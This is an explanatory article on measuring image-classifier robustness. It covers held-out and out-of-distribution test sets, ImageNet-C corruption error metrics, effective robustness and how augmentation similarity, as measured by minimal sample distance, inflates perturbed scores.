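# Evaluating Robustness on Held-Out and Out-of-Distribution Perturbations

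## Perturbations, corruption types and the four validation sets

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs differ from its training examples. Researchers measure it by scoring one model on several sets of labelled examples and comparing the scores. A fairly complete evaluation uses four sets: unaltered examples, copies altered in ways that training covered, copies altered in ways it did not, and new examples from another source. Most of the research concerns image classification, but developers can build the same four sets for a language model or a system that reads medical scans.

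### One photograph and its altered copies

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph of a yellow school bus, and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "school bus". Developers train it rather than writing its rules by hand. They collect many photographs with correct labels, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal parameters until its answers mostly match those labels. The training distribution is the population those photographs came from, meaning the mixture of subjects, cameras, weather and framing that a given way of collecting pictures tends to produce. Bus pictures gathered from the web, for example, will probably include plenty of tidy daytime shots and few taken through a wet windscreen at night.

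A validation set is a collection of labelled examples that developers keep out of training. If the bus photograph is in it, a correct answer is some evidence that the classifier recognises buses, whereas the classifier may have only memorised a photograph it was trained on. Accuracy is the share of the set that the classifier labels correctly. Strictly speaking, developers use a validation set to choose between versions of a model and a separate test set for the final score, but robustness papers usually use the validation images of ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs behind most of this work, as the test set.

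A perturbation is a change to an input that should leave its correct answer unchanged. For example, a photo of a bus blurred by camera shake still shows a bus. A typing error in a prompt to a language model is also a perturbation if it doesn't change the question. A corruption type is a family of perturbations that are not designed to fool the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a benchmark with 15 corruption types, and linked them to everyday causes, such as low light for Gaussian noise, quick camera movement for motion blur, and ice crystals on the lens for frost. Each type has several severity levels, five in ImageNet-C. Motion blur might make the bus look slightly soft at the lowest level and turn it into a yellow streak at the highest.

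That streak is a problem for the definition because at some severity the picture no longer shows a recognisable bus, and "school bus" may no longer be the correct answer. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) raises this doubt about heavily corrupted images and also shows that the change is gradual. In its example of images with altered brightness, accuracy had fallen by about 13% at the second level, but the classifier still got more than 80% of the images right. There is no obvious level at which brightness stops being normal variation.

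An augmentation is a perturbation that developers apply to training data to make the model more robust. If they add blurred copies of their training photographs, a later test on blurred photographs uses a perturbation that was already in the training data.

The notation is short and makes plain what stays fixed. Write *f* for the classifier, *x* for an input, *y* for its correct label and *D* for the distribution from which the pairs come. Ordinary accuracy is the probability that *f*(*x*) = *y*. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness by drawing a corruption *c* from a set *C*, applying it to the input, and averaging over the draws:

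E<sub>*c*∼*C*</sub> [ P<sub>(*x*,*y*)∼*D*</sub> ( *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y* ) ]

The input has changed, but the label *y* has not. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, add to this definition the condition that the training distribution must contain none of the corruptions in *C*. This condition matters because a developer can compute the same average even when the training distribution contains some of them.

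Unlike corruptions, adversarial perturbations are small changes found by searching for one that makes a particular classifier mislabel a particular image. The resulting score therefore describes the worst case within a limit on the size of the change, while corruption robustness describes an average. *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (Spratling, 2023) says that these changes often look like faint random noise to a human.

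Corruptions and adversarial perturbations both produce a synthetic shift, a difference between training and test data that a program makes by altering existing examples. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) uses "natural shift" only for data sets of unmodified images, such as ones that other people collected differently. Such a data set could include a photograph of a school bus taken at dusk in another country with a cheaper camera.

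### What stays fixed in each set

Suppose the developers of the bus classifier used blur and noise as augmentations. The four sets then look like this.

| Set | Photographs | Alteration | The bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Kept out of training, same source as the training data | None | As taken |
| Perturbed | The same photographs | Types that training or tuning covered | With motion blur |
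| Hold-out | The same photographs | Types kept out of training, tuning and model selection | Behind a checkerboard of blank squares |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | Newly collected from another source | None | A different bus, at dusk |

The original, perturbed and hold-out sets contain the same photographs with the same labels, and differ only in the alteration applied. Every altered photograph therefore has an unaltered version. Wang and colleagues treat this one-to-one correspondence as what separates corruption benchmarks from the data sets common in research on generalising to new domains, which lack it. The correspondence makes it possible to attribute errors to the alteration. If a classifier labels a bus correctly in the original photograph but incorrectly in the blurred version, the blur caused the error.

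The OOD set allows no such comparison, because the task and the list of labels stay the same but nearly everything else may differ at once, including the subjects, the backgrounds, the cameras and the people who assigned the labels. Keeping the labels the same can mean using only the classes that two datasets share. ObjectNet, a collection of objects photographed in varied scenes, shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, so Taori and colleagues compared each model's ObjectNet score with its score on ImageNet test images from those classes.

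### Holding out examples and holding out transformations

Developers can hold out both examples and transformations from a model's training data. An ordinary validation split holds out only examples. If developers blur 100,000 photographs and then set aside a random tenth of them, the validation set contains new photographs with the same kind of blur as the training set. A high score shows that the classifier can recognize new photographs under that blur, but not that it can handle a transformation missing from training, such as a checkerboard pattern.

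Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, compare robustness to a second learning task, in which the augmentations are the training set and the corruption types are the test set. Both sets are tiny, since several well-known augmentation schemes combine only about ten basic transformations and ImageNet-C has 15 corruption types. Nobody would trust an image classifier trained on ten photographs and tested on the same fifteen in paper after paper. Mintun and colleagues conclude that the field needs to hold out transformations for testing, even though the underlying photographs can all come from the ImageNet validation set.

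Splits that hold out only examples are still common, and they are fine as long as everyone knows what they measure. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) trained language models to give stable answers when the wording of a prompt changes, and states explicitly what each split holds out. The validation data reuse the training tasks and templates (the fixed wordings into which examples are inserted) and hold out only examples. The test data include 11 data sets for tasks absent from the 48 training sets, with their own templates. Because task and wording change together in that test, a lower score would not by itself show that new wording was the cause. The four-set scheme avoids this problem by changing the transformation alone before changing the data.

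The data for *VCLMU* (2026), a model that predicts how cells respond to genetic interventions, are split by intervention rather than by cell. The test set contains 25% of the interventions and every cell that received one of them. (Biologists call these interventions "perturbations", but unlike image corruptions, they are meant to change the outcome.) Splitting by cell would have tested the model on new cells under interventions already in its training data. Even with the split by intervention, a test intervention may have occurred in the separate data used for pretraining, the broad first stage of training before the model is adapted to a task.

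A corruption type is unseen only relative to a given model's training data. Photographs scraped from the web include blurred and heavily compressed ones, and Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most ImageNet-C types are therefore no longer new to models trained on such data. The same set of blurred images can thus be a hold-out set for one model and a perturbed set for another. Leaving a type off the list of augmentations doesn't guarantee that it is new to the model either, since a different augmentation may produce similar images.

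### How usage varies

Some papers use these terms differently. In *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery*, Mishra, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) chose all the settings of their method on four "held-out" corruptions of CIFAR-100-C, a counterpart of ImageNet-C with small images. They use "held-out" for the corruption types reserved for tuning, which is almost the opposite of its meaning in the four-set scheme, where a type that has guided tuning belongs to the perturbed set.

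The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is used inconsistently. *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (Pokharel and Agrawal, 2023) surveyed 18 papers, mostly on language, that used "out-of-domain" or "out-of-distribution". Eleven trained on one data set and tested on another, three tested on a different subset of the same data set, and four did both. Spratling notes that some authors use "OOD" for changed pictures of known objects, which the classifier should still label correctly, and others use it for pictures of objects outside the classifier's list, which it should reject. Spratling also considers the boundary between in- and out-of-distribution data arbitrary, which seems right in principle, since any photograph outside the training set differs from it somehow. The four-set scheme avoids this problem by setting the boundary according to where the data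 came from and which alterations training covered. Developers can look both up, at least for models whose training data they know.

Hendrycks and Dietterich use "perturbation" more narrowly, only for slight changes across a sequence of frames. They test whether the classifier's prediction stays the same across the sequence, whether or not it is correct.

### Reading four scores

A hypothetical model might score 90% on the original set, 84% on the perturbed set, 66% on the hold-out set and 58% on the OOD set.

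The model's accuracy is 6 points lower on the perturbed set than on the original, a net loss of 60 correct answers on 1,000 photographs. Both sets contain the same photographs, so the alterations must have caused the drop. The drop is modest, which suggests that the model copes with the perturbation types it trained on, at the severities tested. Milder blur would have produced a smaller drop and stronger blur a larger one. The 84% score is not enough to tell whether the model has become generally robust, because a model that had learned to handle only blur and noise could score the same.

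The 18 points between perturbed and hold-out look like the answer to that question, and the natural reading is that much of the robustness was specific to the types in training. But the hold-out types might simply be harder. A checkerboard that hides half the bus removes information that mild blur leaves in place, and any model would do worse on it. To tell these explanations apart one needs a baseline, meaning a similar model trained without the extra augmentations. Two invented baselines show how much depends on it:

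| | Perturbed | Hold-out |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 84% | 66% |
| Baseline A | 70% | 52% |
| Baseline B | 66% | 66% |

The scores of 84% on familiar types and 66% on held-out types are consistent with either baseline. With baseline A, the held-out types are 18 points harder for a model that trained on neither group, and the augmentations raised scores by 14 points on both, so the robustness carried over fully and the gap is due entirely to difficulty. With baseline B, the two groups are equally hard, and the augmentations raised scores by 18 points on familiar types but not at all on held-out ones.

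Mintun and colleagues addressed this by matching difficulty in advance. They chose new corruption types and severities so that a model with only default augmentation made about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C (57.7% and 58.1%). The two groups may still not be equally hard for other models, but the matching answers the simplest form of the objection.

An average over a few types can also mislead. If the hold-out set contains five types, a score of 66% could mean about 66% on each, or 78% on four and 18% on the fifth. In the second case, the model has one severe weakness and is otherwise not far below its perturbed score. Adding photographs does not help, because five types are still a small sample of all the things that can happen to a picture.

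The 8-point difference between hold-out and OOD is the least informative, because the two sets differ in both photographs and alterations. It makes more sense to compare the OOD score of 58% with the 90% on the original set. That 32-point drop may have causes other than a lack of robustness, since the new labels may contain more mistakes or the new pictures may be harder for anybody. Taori and colleagues therefore relied on natural-shift sets whose labels people had carefully reviewed, and cite evidence that humans score about as well on ImageNetV2, a later re-collection of the ImageNet test set, as on the original. Without such a check, a gap between two sources is hard to interpret. The OOD score can even be the higher one. When Pokharel and Agrawal trained a language model on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, it scored 49% on that set's own test questions and 84% on those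 of another set, QASC, presumably because the QASC questions were easier for it.

Comparing two models on the OOD set brings in one more confusion, which is that models with higher original accuracy tend to have higher accuracy everywhere. Taori and colleagues give the example of a model that goes from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second has the better shifted score and by far the larger drop. Their remedy is effective robustness, defined as

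ρ(*f*) = acc<sub>2</sub>(*f*) − β(acc<sub>1</sub>(*f*)),

where acc<sub>1</sub> is accuracy on the original set, acc<sub>2</sub> is accuracy on the shifted set, and β is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same original accuracy typically reach. If ordinary models at 90% usually score 58% on this OOD set, the invented model's effective robustness is zero, and all its work on blur and noise has bought nothing there. If they usually score 50%, it is 8 points, and the same 58% is a good result.

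## Scoring a model on the original and perturbed sets

Developers score a classifier on the original set by running it once over the photographs and calculating its error rate, the share it labels incorrectly. For a perturbed set, they must also decide which alterations to apply, how strong to make them, and how to combine dozens of error rates into one number. Most image papers use the same choices as ImageNet-C, often with small changes that make their scores hard to compare.

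### Building ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich started from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet and wrote a program for each of 15 corruption types, in four groups.

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation (stretching small regions), pixelation, JPEG compression |

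Each program takes a photograph and a severity from 1 to 5. Running all 15 programs at every severity gives 75 altered copies of each photograph, or 3.75 million images in total. Where possible, the programs add random variation, so that each photograph gets its own fog cloud, for example. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, which turned out to matter a good deal.

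Hendrycks and Dietterich intended ImageNet-C for testing models that had not trained on its corruptions. They supply four extra corruption types for tuning, and they ask researchers who train on the benchmark's own corruptions to say so. The scoring formulas are the same whether ImageNet-C's images serve as a perturbed set or a hold-out set.

Because every altered image has an original, developers can compare a model's answers image by image and count the correct answers lost and gained, as well as the net loss. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 photographs right unaltered and 840 right with blur. It may have lost 70 correct answers and gained 10, since a little blur sometimes changes a wrong answer to a right one. It may also have lost 150 and gained 90, in which case blur changes its answers far more often than the 6-point drop suggests.

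Pairing also makes the estimate of the drop more precise. If the blurred images came from 1,000 different photographs, the standard error of the 6-point difference would be about 1.5 points, because one batch might happen to contain harder pictures. If both sets use the same photographs, and the model loses 70 correct answers and gains 10 after blurring, the standard error is about 0.9 points. With 50,000 photographs the standard error is small either way, but a medical test set may contain only a few hundred scans.

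### Corruption error

Write E<sub>*s*,*c*</sub>(*f*) for the error rate of classifier *f* on corruption type *c* at severity *s*. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the five error rates for a type and divide by the same sum for a reference model. Their reference is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

CE<sub>*c*</sub>(*f*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> E<sub>*s*,*c*</sub>(*f*) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> E<sub>*s*,*c*</sub>(AlexNet)

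This ratio is the corruption error for one type, and the mean corruption error (mCE) is its average over the 15 types. Dividing by AlexNet's error adjusts for some types being harder than others. For example, AlexNet's average error is 92.3% on impulse noise and 56.5% on altered brightness.

The relative corruption error measures how much worse the classifier gets, by subtracting its error on unaltered photographs first:

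Relative CE<sub>*c*</sub>(*f*) = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> (E<sub>*s*,*c*</sub>(*f*) − E<sub>clean</sub>(*f*)) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> (E<sub>*s*,*c*</sub>(AlexNet) − E<sub>clean</sub>(AlexNet))

The published results for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, give a worked example for two corruption types. The error rates on corrupted images are averages over the five severities, and those for ResNet-50 are calculated from its published ratios.

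| | Unaltered | Gaussian noise | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, error | 43.5% | 88.6% | 81.9% |
| ResNet-50, error | 23.9% | 70.9% | 54.1% |
| Corruption error | | 70.9 / 88.6 = 0.80 | 54.1 / 81.9 = 0.66 |
| Relative corruption error | | 47.0 / 45.1 = 1.04 | 30.2 / 38.4 = 0.79 |

The mean of the two corruption errors is 0.73. Over all 15 corruption types, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0. Papers write these ratios as either percentages or decimals.

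Hendrycks and Dietterich printed the second formula without brackets, so a reader could mistakenly subtract the clean error only once, from the whole sum. That would give 0.83 for Gaussian noise, but their results table has 104, so they must have subtracted it at every severity. *MedMNIST-C* (2024), a corruption benchmark for medical images, includes the brackets. It also replaces the plain error rate with a balanced one, because some of its datasets have far more examples of one class than another.

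ResNet-50 makes many fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy pictures, but noise raises its error rate slightly more, by 47 percentage points compared with 45 for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded from results like this that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better overall accuracy. Other networks were more robust than ResNet-50. DenseNet-121, for example, makes more errors on unaltered photographs (25.6%) but has a lower mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8).

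A model that guesses at random is equally inaccurate on clean and corrupted photographs, so its relative corruption error is zero, the same score a perfectly robust model would get. Relative corruption error should therefore be reported together with clean error.

### The choice of reference model

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline will do as the reference, which is true for a single corruption type. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) points out that dividing by a fixed model's errors only rescales each type by a constant, so the order of the models on that type stays the same. But in the average over types, those constants act as weights. One point of error on brightness adds 1/56.5 to the sum, and one point on impulse noise adds 1/92.3, so brightness counts for about 1.6 times as much.

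These weights can change which model ranks first. Suppose one model has error rates of 32% on brightness and 72% on Gaussian noise, and another has 38% and 65%. Their plain averages are 52% and 51.5%, so the second model is slightly ahead. mCE divides each error rate by AlexNet's on the same corruption before averaging, which gives 0.69 and 0.70 and puts the first model ahead. Neither ranking is wrong, but the mCE ranking depends partly on which corruptions caused more errors in AlexNet, a network from 2012.

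Later papers have also changed the reference while keeping the name "mCE". *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the errors of VGG16-BN, so its best model's score of 0.75 is not comparable to ResNet-50's 0.767 on ImageNet-C. The measure is still informative within that benchmark, where one model has a clean accuracy above 97% but an mCE of 1.85. *PushPull-Net* (2024) uses "mCE" for a plain average error with no reference model. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and the AlexNet version, which seems the safest practice.

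Even a single paper can give different mCE figures for the same model. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) lists an ordinary ResNet-50 at both 0.753 and 1.00. The first figure covers all 15 corruption types and uses AlexNet as the reference. The second covers 12 types and uses that same ResNet-50 as the reference, so it is 1.00 by definition.

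### How two models can swap places

In the earlier example from Taori and colleagues, model A falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. The measure determines which model looks more robust.

Calculating effective robustness, ρ, requires β, the accuracy expected of an ordinary model on the shifted set. Taori and colleagues estimate β from models trained on the standard ImageNet training set with no robustness method. They convert each model's accuracies on the original and shifted sets to logits, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the accuracy, and fit a straight line through the resulting pairs. The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so a slope of one means that the shift multiplies those odds by the same factor for every model.

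Suppose the shift halves an ordinary model's odds of answering correctly. For a model at 80% accuracy, odds of 4 to 1 fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7%. For a model at 90%, odds of 9 to 1 fall to 4.5 to 1, or 81.8%. Model A, which drops from 80% to 75%, is therefore 8.3 points better than expected, and model B, which drops from 90% to 76%, is 5.8 points worse. The drop in accuracy alone is a poor basis for comparing models that start at different accuracies, because an ordinary model at 80% would lose 13.3 points and one at 90% only 8.2, though neither is unusually robust.

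Adding an invented reference model that falls from 70% to 50% makes it possible to compute the corruption errors too.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under the shift | 75% | 76% | B |
| Corruption error | 25 / 50 = 0.50 | 24 / 50 = 0.48 | B |
| Accuracy drop | 5 points | 14 points | A |
| Relative corruption error | 5 / 20 = 0.25 | 14 / 20 = 0.70 | A |
| Effective robustness | +8.3 points | −5.8 points | A |

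*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for systems that count people in crowds, uses another variant, the rise in error as a percentage of the model's own clean error. By that measure, A's error grows by 25% and B's by 140%. The measure penalizes accurate models, since going from 1% to 3% error counts as a 200% rise.

Such disagreements also occur with real models. *From Code to Field* (2025) tests classifiers of mango leaf disease and reports a lower mCE for the Xception network than for the two ResNets. But on several noise types, Xception's relative corruption error is above 130, compared with 100 for the reference model, ResNet-101.

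Someone who has to choose between A and B for use under this shift should take B, because it gives more correct answers. Effective robustness is for a different purpose, judging whether a training method adds anything that better accuracy would not have brought anyway. Even there it can mislead on its own, because a method can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, the shifted accuracy of a model *f*′ that received some robustness treatment minus that of the model *f* it came from:

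τ(*f*′) = acc<sub>2</sub>(*f*′) − acc<sub>2</sub>(*f*)

If A were the result of applying such a treatment to B, τ would be 75 − 76 = −1 point. The treatment would have produced a model with high effective robustness, but it would have lowered accuracy by 1 point under the shift and by 10 points on the original set. Taori and colleagues count a method as useful only if both ρ and τ are positive.

Some of their results show a positive τ. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 42.13% accuracy on their corruption tests and a version trained on Gaussian noise averaged 45.56%, so τ was 3.4 points. A version trained on four corruption types had a τ of 9.7 points, but its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 3.4 points lower than the ordinary model's.

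### What the average conceals

All these measures usually start from an average over corruption types. The types have little in common, so the average can rise even when accuracy on some of them falls. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) trained Inception v3, another image classifier, with Gaussian noise as an augmentation. Its average accuracy over 11 other ImageNet-C types rose from 45.0% to 52.6%. Accuracy on shot noise, which resembles Gaussian noise, rose from 38.7% to 67.5%, but accuracy on fog fell from 60.0% to 54.0% and on contrast from 45.2% to 39.0%.

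The mix of corruptions in the benchmark determines how much such a gain counts. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness by weighting each corruption by a probability meant to approximate how often it occurs in the world. But ImageNet-C weights all 15 types equally, so noise makes up a fifth of the score, and noise and blur together make up 7 of the 15 types. Impulse noise, which comes from bit errors, is probably less common in photographs than a change in brightness.

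Lopes and colleagues measured what this does to the score of a noise-based method. Their augmentation, Patch Gaussian, adds noise to a random square of each training image. On the 12 types without extra compression, it lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 1.00 to 0.872. With the three noise types excluded, it lowered mCE only to 0.969. In their type-by-type results, those three types account for about four fifths of the total gain. The method still improved results somewhat on each of the other nine types, so it did more than fit noise, but a reader who saw only 0.872 would greatly overestimate how much it helps on blurred images.

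Averaging over severities loses information too. Suppose one model has error rates of 20%, 25%, 30%, 40% and 60% at the five levels of blur, and another has 31%, 33%, 35%, 37% and 39%. Both average 35%, but the first is better on mildly blurred photographs and the second on badly blurred ones. Mild blur is presumably more common in most uses. The range of severities also affects how far apart models can score. If the highest levels destroy most of what is in the picture, every model's error approaches 100% and every ratio approaches 1, so real differences between models look smaller.

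Reporting results by perturbation type and severity can reveal failures that an average hides. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) reports the error in the worst scenario separately from the averages, since a method can lower the average error without fixing a severe failure in one scenario.

### JPEG compression in the released files

JPEG saves space by discarding fine detail, and noise consists largely of fine detail, so compressing a noisy picture changes the noise. Testing a classifier on the downloaded ImageNet-C files therefore measures its performance on noise plus compression, while running the corruption programs and passing the result straight to the classifier measures its performance on noise alone. More detailed tables would not reveal this difference.

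Ford and colleagues found that compressing the perturbed images can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Their noise-trained Inception v3 was 57% accurate on the strongest Gaussian noise when they applied it in memory, but 10% accurate on the released, compressed files. In one pair of images that look nearly identical to a person, the model labelled the uncompressed one "space shuttle" with 99% confidence and the compressed one "submarine" with 52%. Compression affected the ordinary Inception v3 much less. Its accuracy on Gaussian noise, averaged over all severities, was 40.3% in memory and 36.6% on the files.

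Lopes and colleagues' results show the same effect for Patch Gaussian, after correcting for the difference in reference models. Their augmented ResNet-50 made 42% fewer errors than the ordinary ResNet-50 on shot noise applied in memory, but only 12% fewer on the released files. A paper could honestly report either figure, but the first makes the augmentation look much more effective.

The in-memory score is the right one for measuring what noise alone does to a classifier. The released files may be closer to what a deployed model receives, because phones and cameras also compress the noisy pictures they take. Taori and colleagues ran most of their corruptions both ways, and a paper that reports only one score needs to state which one it used.

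### What the perturbed score establishes

Despite these difficulties, the perturbed score is a good way to check whether training for a known perturbation worked. Developers only need to compare the model with a baseline trained without the augmentation, using the same photographs with that one perturbation. They don't have to average over different types of perturbation or divide by a reference model's errors. The training clearly worked for Inception v3 and Gaussian noise applied in memory, where the score rose from 40.3% to 67.5%.

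Ford and colleagues also trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with fairly strong Gaussian noise added. It reached 99.9% accuracy on the training pictures but only 77.5% on test pictures with the same noise, while a normally trained network reaches 95% on clean test pictures. Measuring accuracy only on the training pictures would have made the network look far more robust to noise than it was.

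## How training on similar perturbations raises the perturbed score

Scores on corrupted images have risen a lot. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's corruption types to CIFAR-10, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reported an average accuracy of 86% as the best result at the time. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) reached 93.54%. Researchers usually leave the benchmark's own corruption types out of training, but augmentations that produce similar images can still raise the score.

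### Shifted copies and motion blur

Mintun and colleagues showed this with a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained several models, each with one basic kind of transformation as its augmentation, which overlaid copies of each training image that had been transformed by random amounts. Some models trained on geometric changes, such as sideways shifts, others on colour changes, and none on motion blur. On test images with motion blur, the models with geometric augmentations did much better than a model trained on clean images, while those with colour augmentations did no better.

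The difference comes from the training images. A camera that moves during an exposure records the subject at many neighbouring positions and adds them together. Overlaying a few shifted copies of a bus does roughly the same thing with fewer positions. The geometric models had in effect trained on a crude motion blur, and excluding only the program called "motion blur" from training would not have prevented this.

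### Measuring how alike two transformations are

To go beyond one example, Mintun and colleagues measured how similar two transformations are by comparing their effects on a neural network's internal features. Comparing pixels would not work, because two random draws of the same noise look the same but differ at almost every pixel.

They start with a classifier trained with only default augmentation, so that it has not adapted to the transformations under study. For an image *x*, the activations in its last hidden layer, just before the output, form a vector *h*(*x*). A transformation *t* gets a vector of its own, which is the average change it causes:

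*v*(*t*) = E<sub>*x*</sub> [ *h*(*t*(*x*)) − *h*(*x*) ]

The average is over a fixed sample of images (100 for CIFAR-10). Subtracting *h*(*x*) removes most of what depends on the subject of the picture and leaves the effect of the transformation. The distance between two transformations is the Euclidean distance between their vectors.

An augmentation scheme usually produces many different transformations, and so does a corruption type. The obvious way to compare a scheme with a corruption is to take the distance between their averages, where *a* is a random augmentation and *c* a random instance of the corruption:

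*d*<sub>avg</sub> = ‖ E<sub>*a*</sub>[*v*(*a*)] − E<sub>*c*</sub>[*v*(*c*)] ‖

Measuring distance from a scheme's average works badly for varied schemes. In a feature space with only two dimensions, for example, impulse noise might sit at (10, 0) and motion blur at (0, 10). A scheme that applies noise to 10% of the training images and blur to the rest has its average at (1, 9), which is 12.7 units from impulse noise. Raising the share of noise to 50% reduces the distance to 7.1 units. If this distance predicted errors, the 10% scheme would do far worse than the 50% scheme on noisy test images.

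Mintun and colleagues trained models on real mixtures of these two corruptions and found otherwise. The distance between averages grew in a straight line as the share of noise fell, but the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost no training image had noise. They attribute this to the ability of neural networks to memorise rare examples. A useful measure should therefore depend on how close the scheme ever comes to the corruption, and much less on how often. Their minimal sample distance (MSD) replaces the average augmentation with the nearest one:

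*d*<sub>MSD</sub> = min<sub>*a*∈*A*</sub> ‖ *v*(*a*) − E<sub>*c*</sub>[*v*(*c*)] ‖

*A* is a finite sample of augmentations drawn from the scheme. In the two-dimensional example, MSD is close to zero for both the 10% scheme and the 50% scheme. MSD depends on the sample size, since 100,000 draws will usually include a nearer neighbour than 100 draws. A fair comparison between schemes therefore needs the same number of draws from each.

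### The test over 512 schemes

Mintun and colleagues took nine common transformations, five geometric and four of colour, and used each of their 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 subsets as an augmentation scheme. Within a scheme, the program applies transformations one after another or overlays separately altered copies. For each scheme, they measured a trained model's error on each of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C. They also used 100,000 sampled augmentations to calculate the scheme's MSD to each type.

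They then calculated the rank correlation between distance and error, which is 1 if a scheme nearer to the corruption always has a lower error and about 0 if the two are unrelated. It was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types and highest for impulse noise (0.90) and motion blur (0.86). The exceptions were pixelation (0.35), JPEG compression (0.33) and brightness (0.27).

A correlation like this could also come from the variety of the training images. A scheme with eight transformations is more likely to produce a near neighbour than a scheme with two, and the added variety might itself make models more robust. One reply is that each added transformation brings a scheme closer to only some perturbations. Adding "solarize", which puts bright pixels into an image, brings a scheme much closer to impulse noise but hardly any closer to motion blur, and adding sideways shifts does the opposite.

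More direct evidence comes from an experiment with AugMix, a published scheme that mixes several altered copies of an image. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix, sorted them by their distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, and trained models on parts of the list. A model trained on only about 100 of the nearest transformations was about 1 point more accurate than one trained with the full scheme, which would have supplied some 5 million different ones, so variety alone can't explain the improvement. Training only on the farthest transformations lowered accuracy by about 5 points.

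The gain of 1 point is small, though, which fits the mixture experiment. Full AugMix already produces near neighbours occasionally, and training on them more often adds little. Adding transformations aimed at other corruptions to a broad scheme should therefore lower the score only slightly on the corruptions it already covers.

Part of the benefit may not require learning new features. In another experiment, Mintun and colleagues kept a network's trained weights fixed and used augmented images to recompute only the statistics that rescale its internal activations. Errors still correlated with MSD, though less strongly than after full training.

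MSD fails in some cases. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the network's features may represent changes in brightness poorly, because brightness is a single property that varies a lot between ordinary photographs. Using a different network for the features left the overall pattern intact but reduced the correlation for brightness to 0.08. MSD also failed to predict errors on fog for AutoAugment, which uses transformations chosen by an automatic search to raise accuracy on unaltered images. And it gave a large distance between impulse noise and another speckled noise that Mintun and colleagues consider conceptually similar. A small MSD is therefore a good reason to suspect that a model has trained on something like the test corruption, but a large MSD is weaker evidence that the corruption is new to the model.

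The names of corruptions are probably a worse guide. The noise-based augmentation Patch Gaussian is close to the noise corruptions but also to glass blur. Glass blur swaps neighbouring pixels at random, so it resembles noise more than it resembles other blurs.

### Why noise training makes fog harder

An augmentation's similarity to some corruptions explains why it helps on those, but not why it lowers accuracy on others. For example, training on noise lowered Inception v3's accuracy on fog and contrast. Yin and colleagues explain such losses by the spatial frequencies that a corruption changes.

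Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves vary slowly across the picture and carry its broad areas of light and dark, while high-frequency waves carry edges and fine texture. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave. Yin and colleagues applied it to the difference between the corrupted image and the original, *C*(*X*) − *X*, and averaged the results over the validation images. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Natural images are strongest at low frequencies, so noise overwhelms their fine detail first. Fog and changes of contrast act mainly at low frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) repeated the calculation on a logarithmic scale, which also revealed fog's weaker high-frequency part.

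The hypothesis is that noise training teaches a model to ignore fine detail and rely on broad patterns. This should help when a corruption damages the detail and hurt when it damages the broad patterns. The table shows some of Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10-C results, averaged over severities. The model in the last column was trained without noise but with an input filter that removes high frequencies.

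| Accuracy on | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise in training | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% |
| Impulse noise | 54.3% | 83.1% | 60.0% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% |
| Motion blur | 80.8% | 77.2% | 86.1% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% |

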